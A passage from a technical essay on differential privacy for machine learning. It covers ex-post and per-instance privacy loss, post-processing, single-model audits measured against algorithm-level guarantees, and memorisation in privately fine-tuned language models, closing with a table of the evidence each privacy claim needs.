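Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy First*, instead fix the output. They consider an analyst who needs a certain level of accuracy and reruns a private algorithm until the result is accurate enough. Nobody knows in advance how many runs this will take, so there may be no finite ε that covers the whole procedure. But if the analyst stops after k runs, each with a guarantee of ε, the privacy loss is at most kε. Ligett and colleagues call this loss the *ex-post* privacy loss and define it as the largest log-likelihood ratio at the released output over all pairs of neighbouring datasets.

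Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, fix the dataset, the record and the output:

| Measure | Datasets compared | Outputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Every neighbouring pair | All |
| Per-instance privacy | The actual dataset, with and without one record | All |
| Ex-post privacy | Every neighbouring pair | The one released |
| Ex-post per-instance privacy | The actual dataset, with and without one record | The one released |

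Suppose a curator publishes a count plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true count is 0 without Alice and 1 with her. This is the Gaussian case with μ = 1, so if the published value is o, the log-likelihood ratio is o − 0.5.

An attacker who starts with even odds that Alice is in the data can multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

| Published value o | Log ratio | Probability that Alice is in the data |
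|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 92% |

A value of 0.5 leaves the odds that Alice is in the data unchanged, while a value of 3 multiplies them by about 12. Redberg and Wang take the absolute value of the log ratio, so they would report losses of 1.5, 0 and 2.5. The mechanism's guarantee is ε ≈ 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With Alice in the data, the log ratio exceeds 4.38 only about five times in 100,000.

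The curator can also calculate the FPR, which Zhang and colleagues say nobody can supply for a large commercial model. Without Alice's record, the published value would be 3 or more 0.13% of the time. The curator can calculate this without retraining because they know the exact distribution of the noise.

### What the calculation requires

The curator needs both the dataset and the distribution of outputs, but nobody can calculate that distribution for the weights of a neural network. Removing Alice's record usually changes the weights at least slightly. When it does, and training involves no randomness, the released weights have probability 1 with her record and 0 without it, so the log ratio is infinite.

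Redberg and Wang work out the loss for simpler models, such as logistic regression. Their training method adds a random term to the total loss and then finds the weights that minimise the sum. For a given dataset, each set of weights corresponds to exactly one value of the random term. So the curator can start from the released weights, work out which random term would have produced them with Alice's record and which without, and compare the two probabilities. (The formula includes a correction for how tightly the weights depend on the random term.)

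In an example with two classes of points, those nearest the boundary between them had the highest privacy loss when the noise was small. When the noise pushed the model far from its best fit, the points it predicted worst had the highest privacy loss.

### Why the loss itself can be secret

Telling each person their own privacy loss can reveal the data. Redberg and Wang show this with a noisy count like the one above. Suppose an attacker knows that her own record is not in the dataset. The true count is 0, the published value is 0.1, and the curator tells her that her privacy loss is 0.4. If the true count is c, adding her record would make it c + 1, so her loss is |0.1 − c − 0.5|. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives c = 0 or c = −0.8. A count must be a whole number, so she learns that it is exactly 0 despite the noise.

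Wang had already advised curators to keep per-instance losses as confidential certificates and not to share them even with the people who contributed data. Redberg and Wang found ways to share useful information about these losses. The simplest is to publish a formula that gives an upper bound on a person's loss. The formula uses only that person's record and the released model, so publishing it causes no additional privacy loss. For logistic regression and similar models, the bound doesn't get worse as the number of features grows.

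They also describe a tighter estimate that does use the dataset, with noise added. In a test on 30,000 credit-card customers, they split a total budget of ε = 1 into 0.2 for the model and 0.8 for the information needed to estimate people's losses. The estimates were much more accurate than the simple bound, but giving the model a smaller budget makes it less accurate.

### Ranking every record in one model

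The same calculation can show which records a particular model exposes most. LeBlond, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models*, trained logistic regression on two features from the Adult dataset and added noise directly to the weights. The density of the noise fell exponentially with distance, at a rate β proportional to ε. For each row of the data, the log ratio was therefore

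β × (distance from the released weights to the noise-free weights without that row − distance from the released weights to the noise-free weights with it).

They ranked the rows by the absolute value of this number and called the result a *privacy profile*. They used a geometric approximation to avoid retraining for every row. In a test with six features, the approximation's error was under 0.2% of the distance between the noise-free weights with and without the row.

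The profile depends on the noise that was drawn. If the released weights are equally far from both sets of noise-free weights, the row's loss is zero, even if the row strongly influences the model. This corresponds to publishing 0.5 in the count example.

LeBlond and colleagues then averaged the profiles over many releases and divided by β. The result was level at low and high values of ε, with a transition between them spanning roughly a factor of ten. They conclude that values of ε outside the transition aren't worth trying, because moving ε further below or above it doesn't change privacy.

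That conclusion doesn't follow from the curves. If the loss divided by β is constant, the loss itself is proportional to ε, so halving ε still halves it. The transition is also fairly small. At high ε, the released weights stay close to the noise-free ones, and the loss divided by β is about equal to the distance between the two noise-free models. At low ε, the noise moves the weights far away in a random direction, and only the part of the distance between the models that lies along that direction counts. With two weights, this part averages 2/π, or 64%, of the distance. The transition is still a useful marker because it occurs where the noise is about as large as the distance between the models, so the log ratio is roughly 1. Well below that point, most releases reveal little about any row.

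### When someone processes the output

An ordinary differential privacy guarantee still holds after post-processing, but an ex-post guarantee may not, because its bound depends on the output, which processing changes. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) gives the example of a mechanism that publishes a value along with its noise level, which determines a privacy bound between 0.1 and 10. If someone discards the noise level, the value alone could have come with any bound in that range, so only the bound of 10 is safe.

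They solve this by treating the bound as part of the output, so processing can change the value but the original bound stays attached to it. They proved that with this change, the original ex-post definition, which has no δ, still holds after processing. When processing merges several outputs into one, the new likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the old ones, so it is below the attached bound if all the old ratios were.

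A version that lets the bound fail with probability δ doesn't survive. A small example shows why. Suppose the mechanism promises a likelihood ratio of at most 2, except in 1% of runs:

| Output | Probability with Alice's record | Probability without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | infinite |
| B | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| C | 59% | 80% | 0.74 |

Only output A breaks the limit, and it occurs in 1% of runs, so the mechanism meets the guarantee. Merging A and B into a single output, "A or B", gives probabilities of 41% and 20%. Their ratio is 2.05, which exceeds the limit in 41% of runs. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy doesn't have this problem. With e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.01, it allows the merged output a probability of up to 2 × 20% + 1% = 41%.

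Räisä and colleagues proved that an ex-post version of Rényi differential privacy still holds after the output is processed. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) had independently proposed the same definition in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*. Their paper also uses an ex-post version of the ordinary (ε, δ) inequality, but whether that version still holds after processing is unknown. The paper shows that such definitions are useful when a developer tries several private training methods with different values of ε and keeps the best model. The ex-post privacy loss is then only about twice the ε of the method that produced that model, even if some of the rejected methods had a much larger ε.

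These theorems cover bounds that hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, but processing can raise the realised log ratio for one person. Suppose the noisy count comes out at 0.5, which gives a log ratio of 0 for Alice, and the curator publishes only whether the value was above zero. The answer "yes" has a probability of 84% with her record and 50% without it, so the log ratio rises to 0.52. A curator who worked out Alice's loss from the full value therefore can't quote that figure to people who see only the "yes". The yes-or-no answer still reveals less on average, since the mean log ratio over all the values that could have come out with Alice in the data falls from 0.5 to about 0.26.

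## Deciding what the number allows one to claim

An auditor who has computed ε\* knows how much one model's losses on its training records differ from its losses on other records. Customers and regulators usually have broader questions, such as whether the training algorithm is private or whether the company can safely release the model. Negoescu and colleagues proved a theorem that connects ε\* to the algorithm, but it supports only limited conclusions.

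### From one model to the algorithm

If the company could draw a new training set from the population and train a new model on it as often as it liked, the auditor could set a separate threshold for each model, so that every model had the same FPR t, and record each model's FNR. Putting t and the average FNR into the formula for ε\* gives a number for the algorithm, which Negoescu and colleagues write as ε̄.

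This number is a lower bound on the ε of differential privacy. To see why, take any record in a training set and swap it for a fresh one from the population. A model trained on the altered dataset has never used the removed record, so its loss on that record falls below the threshold with probability t on average. If the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, putting the record back can raise this probability to at most e^ε · t + δ. The average TPR therefore can't exceed e^ε · t + δ, which is one of the four inequalities behind ε\*. The other three follow in the same way, because differential privacy covers high-loss regions as well as low-loss ones. (Neighbouring datasets here differ by replacing a record, not by adding or removing one.)

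The theorem is

**ε̄ ≤ log E[e^(ε\*)],**

where E is the average over models, each trained on its own fresh training set with its own fresh noise.

To prove it, we hold t fixed and treat each of the four ratios as a function of the FNR η. Two of them, (1 − δ − η)/t and (η − δ)/(1 − t), are straight lines. The other two, (1 − δ − t)/η and (t − δ)/(1 − η), curve upwards. (We can replace a negative numerator with zero, because the 1 in the formula is larger anyway.) All four are therefore convex, and so is their maximum. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. Applying the maximum to the average FNR gives e^ε̄, and averaging the maximum over models gives E[e^(ε\*)]. Taking logarithms completes the proof. With several thresholds, the same argument applies to the whole list of FNRs at once.

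The proof works only if every model has the same FPR. If the auditor instead used one loss threshold for all models, one model might have a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 2%, and another might have 0.1% for both. Their ratios of TPR to FPR are 10 and 1, with an average of 5.5. But the average TPR divided by the average FPR is 10.05/1.05, or about 9.6, so the inequality fails.

Now take δ = 0 and a single threshold with an FPR of 1%. Suppose the algorithm is equally likely to produce a harmless model, with a TPR of 1%, or a leaky one, with a TPR of 50%:

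| | TPR | Largest ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless model | 1% | 1 | ε\* = 0 |
| Leaky model | 50% | 50 | ε\* = 3.91 |
| Algorithm, averaging both | 25.5% | 25.5 | ε̄ = 3.24 |

The average of e^(ε\*) is also 25.5, so the two sides of the theorem are equal here. The average of the two ε\* values is only 1.96, which is why the theorem has to average e^(ε\*).

Either model alone gives a misleading picture of the algorithm. An auditor who has only the harmless model finds no leak, although half of the training runs produce a serious one. An auditor who has only the leaky model gets a figure above ε̄ and can't tell that half of the runs produce a harmless model.

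The algorithm's true ε may also be higher than 3.24, because averaging leaky models with others lowers the estimate. Suppose one can tell from the weights whether a model is leaky, and that Alice's record is typical. The probability that training produces a leaky model whose loss on her record is below the threshold is 25% if the record was in the training set and 0.5% if it was not. The ratio is 50, so the algorithm's ε must be at least ln 50 ≈ 3.91.

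The theorem gives an upper limit on ε̄, which is itself only a lower limit on the algorithm's ε, so the average of e^(ε\*) can't show whether the algorithm is private. If ε̄ is 3.24, at least some of the models the algorithm can produce have an ε\* of 3.24 or more, but the released model may not be one of them.

Estimating the average also requires the retraining that ε\* was designed to avoid, and rare models can dominate the average. If one model in a thousand has an ε\* of 10 and the rest have 0, log E[e^(ε\*)] is about 3.1, but an auditor who trains five models will almost certainly see only zeros. The five models per configuration in Negoescu and colleagues' experiments don't estimate this average either, because the models shared one training set.

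### When the model and the algorithm disagree completely

A training algorithm can have no finite ε and still produce a model with an ε\* near 0. Suppose a hospital trains a model by taking the exact average cholesterol level of a million patients, and the model predicts that average for everyone. If levels range from 100 to 300 mg/dL, replacing one patient moves the average by at most 0.0002 mg/dL. The model's errors on its million patients are therefore distributed almost exactly like its errors on other people, so ε\* is close to 0 at any threshold with enough records on both sides.

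But the algorithm releases an exact average, so it has no finite ε. The risk is also real, because anyone who knows the number of patients could work out Alice's level from the exact averages before and after she joins, as with the two salary statistics mentioned earlier.

The definition of differential privacy applies even to deterministic algorithms, such as boosted decision trees, although Negoescu and colleagues say that one can't talk about lower bounds for them. Every output probability is 0 or 1, so a deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the data fails the definition. Any finite lower bound on its ε is therefore true but uninformative.

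A differentially private algorithm can also produce a model that reveals its training data. Suppose an algorithm returns the same fixed model almost every time, whatever the data, but with probability δ = 10⁻⁵ it returns a lookup table that has zero loss on every training record and a high loss on everything else. This algorithm is (0, δ)-differentially private. If it returns the lookup table, that model's ε\* is infinite, and anyone can tell from the losses which records were in the training set.

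With 1,000 training records, this δ is a hundredth of 1/n, so it follows the usual advice. The expected number of exposed records is only 0.01 per run, but one run in 100,000 exposes all of them. The guarantee is true, but it doesn't protect the people whose data went into that run. An auditor who saw the lookup table would reasonably, but wrongly, reject the claim of (0, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. Any audit at 95% confidence allows for false alarms far more often than once in 100,000 runs.

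The average of e^(ε\*) is infinite for this algorithm, although its true ε is 0. No finite μ holds for such an algorithm, so a company that can publish a μ for its training method rules this case out.

### Language models with the same guarantee

These examples are artificial, so it is worth asking how much real models with the same guarantee differ. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, studied this for language models. (They use "empirical privacy" to mean how little a model memorises, which is different from the definition by Negoescu and colleagues.)

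They used DP-SGD to fine-tune existing language models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2, with 117 million and 774 million weights, on 33,508 emails from the Enron corpus, and two versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors.

For each model and dataset, they usually tried between 15 and 75 combinations of batch size, number of updates and learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They calculated how much noise each combination needed to reach the same ε and δ, and usually trained each one three or four times. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the starting model, to exclude those that leaked little because they had learned little.

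They measured memorisation in three ways:

- The *compression ratio* is the length of a secret, such as an email signature with a phone number, divided by the length of the shortest prompt they could find that makes the model produce it.
- The *verbatim ratio* is how often the model completes a secret exactly when given its beginning.
- The *attribute ratio*, for the invented authors, is how often the right genre appears in at least one of ten answers to "What genre does this author write in?"

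The differences were large. With ε = 8 and a version of TOFU expanded fourfold by paraphrasing, some 7-billion-weight models revealed the genre for more than 80% of the authors tested, while others had learned little about them. The next table gives the standard deviation of the compression ratio for GPT-2, both between settings and between repeated runs with the same settings:

| Model | ε | Between settings | Between repeated runs |
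|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Smaller GPT-2 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Larger GPT-2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Larger GPT-2 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The spread grew with ε and model size. It also grew when Hu and colleagues enlarged the dataset with paraphrases, or when they repeated a secret more densely.

Raising the learning rate, the batch size or the number of updates increased memorisation, even with enough added noise to keep ε the same. The learning rate had the largest effect. For the smaller GPT-2 at ε = 4, multiplying it by a given factor raised the compression ratio about four times as much as multiplying the batch size by the same factor. The number of updates had an effect between the two. Developers often raise these settings to get a more accurate model at a fixed ε, so some of the accuracy they gain comes with more memorisation.

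### Why the same ε can hide different models

Part of the explanation may be that one (ε, δ) pair describes only one point on a privacy profile. Hu and colleagues calculated the profiles of three training runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 updates, each with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The profiles crossed at that point and differed everywhere else. At a smaller δ, the longest run had the lowest ε, and at a larger δ it had the highest.

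Publishing the whole profile would reveal those differences, but not the effect of the learning rate. The learning rate only rescales each noisy update, and an attacker who sees every intermediate model could undo the rescaling, so the standard calculation of ε doesn't include the learning rate. It can still affect what someone learns from the final model.

Hu and colleagues therefore also considered whether the final models had different true values of ε, all below the proved one. They ran one-run audits on the smaller GPT-2, using canaries and the final model's losses. The lower bounds varied between settings but had almost no relationship with memorisation. At ε = 8, their rank correlation with the compression ratio was −0.13. The bounds tended to be higher for models that predicted unseen emails better. For example, when the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.003, memorisation increased,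 but the model's predictions got worse and the audit's bound fell.

The audit may have been too weak to find the true ε. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about ε\*, which also depends only on losses. A model with a low ε\* could still output somebody's phone number when given the right prompt.

### Measuring the model or relying on the guarantee

Hu and colleagues conclude that ε can't serve as a certificate. Suppose a regulator tests one model trained with ε = 8, finds that it memorises little, and approves every model with ε of 8 or less. Another company could train with ε = 4 and a higher learning rate, and its model might memorise more than the one tested. Hu and colleagues recommend that, where the privacy risks are well understood, developers set limits on both the guarantee and the measured leakage.

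The experiment supports only a cautious conclusion, because most of the spread came from different settings, and an algorithm with different settings is a different algorithm. The spread between repeated runs is more direct evidence that one trained model can differ from the next, but it was about half as large. Some of that spread may come from the search for short prompts, which is itself random.

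A more serious problem is that the secrets appeared in more than one record, while the guarantee covered one record at a time. Each Enron secret appeared in 24 to 925 emails. By the simplest rule for groups of records, a guarantee of ε = 8 for one email becomes ε = 192 for 24 emails, which rules out practically nothing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the repetition but consider it less important because they were studying differences between models, not whether ε was low enough. That is partly fair, but the experiment can't show how much models differ in protecting a fact that appears in only one record, which is the case the guarantee covers.

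The stated ε may also be too low. Hu and colleagues calculated it for batches drawn independently at random but trained on shuffled data, and they didn't count the privacy loss from trying many settings on the same private data. Both practices are common. The error from shuffling may vary with the batch size and the number of updates, so models with the same stated ε may not have had exactly the same guarantee.

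The main argument for the guarantee is that it covers untried attacks and untested records. The Enron scores are based on 13 secrets, which Hu and colleagues chose because a model trained without differential privacy had memorised them. A low score is weak evidence that the rest of the 33,508 emails are safe, or that an attacker with a better way of finding prompts would fail. Hu and colleagues found the same patterns when they used the most exposed secret instead of the average, but that analysis was still limited to the same 13 secrets.

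The value of the guarantee's wider coverage depends on ε. At ε = 8 and δ = 0, the guarantee allows an attacker to get both error rates down to about 0.03%, so it permits a model that exposes almost everything about a record. Measuring the model then adds a lot of information. At ε = 1, an attacker can't get both error rates below about 27%, and measuring the model is mostly a way to check that the proof and the code are right.

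*VaultGemma* shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Its team tested about a million training passages and found none memorised. If those passages were a random sample of the training data, we can say with 95% confidence that the model would exactly complete fewer than about three in a million. That limit applies only to the kind of prompt the team tried, while the guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 applies whatever the prompt.

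### Which evidence each claim needs

Someone who claims that an algorithm is private has to state how they calculated ε and δ, as well as the values. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that developers often track the privacy loss under another definition and convert it to (ε, δ) at the end, and that different readings of the same calculation can give substantially different budgets. It also helps to say who the guarantee protects against. DP-SGD protects against someone who has the weights, while users of a deployed language model normally see only its answers. An attack that fails through the public interface may therefore succeed once the developer publishes the weights.

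A claim that a record was *not* used is harder to support than a claim that it was. In the earlier example of a hidden number and a model trained with ε = 2, the rank test would miss more than 99% of the cases where the developer used the page, so a negative result is very weak evidence that the page was left out. Stronger privacy protection in training makes it harder for an outsider to confirm that a developer left a record out.

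A differential privacy guarantee for training doesn't establish that a model is safe to release, because that claim also covers what people type into the finished model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes fine-tuning the smaller GPT-2 with ε of 2, 4 and 8, then trying to identify each of 1,500 new prompts from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The attack picked out the right prompt every time, at every ε. This is consistent with the guarantee, which protects only people whose records were in the training data.

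No test described here can establish that an algorithm is private, that a model is safe to release, or that a model resists every attack. The table gives the evidence that each claim needs:

| Claim | Test or other evidence | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| This algorithm is private | No test is enough. It needs a proof that covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. An audit can only fail to refute it. | ε and δ, and μ or the full curve if available; what counts as a record; how neighbouring datasets differ; how the developer calculated the privacy loss; whether the code samples records as the proof assumes; whether the total includes tuning |
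| This algorithm breaks its guarantee | An audit whose lower bound is above the claimed ε, using many runs, or one run with random inclusion. Without random inclusion, the bound needs a correction for distribution shift. | The confidence level; the numbers of runs and canaries; how the auditor chose the threshold; any assumed shape for the curve; for a corrected bound, the source of non-members and the propensity model |
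| This model leaks to this attack | Error rates on training records and on comparable records that the model never used, summarised as ε\* or as the TPR at a low FPR | The attack and the access it needs; δ; the threshold and which of the four ratios was largest; the sample sizes; a bound based on counts next to any fitted value |
| This record was used | A rank test on a record that its owner drew at random before training, or the reproduction of a long and unpredictable text | The number of alternatives and the rank; the number of prompts tried; other ways the text could have reached the training data |
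| This model is safe to release | No test is enough. A proof and a list of failed attacks support narrower claims. | Whose data the proof covers; which attacks the company tried and with what access; other models or statistics released from the same data; risks outside the training data, such as exposed prompts |
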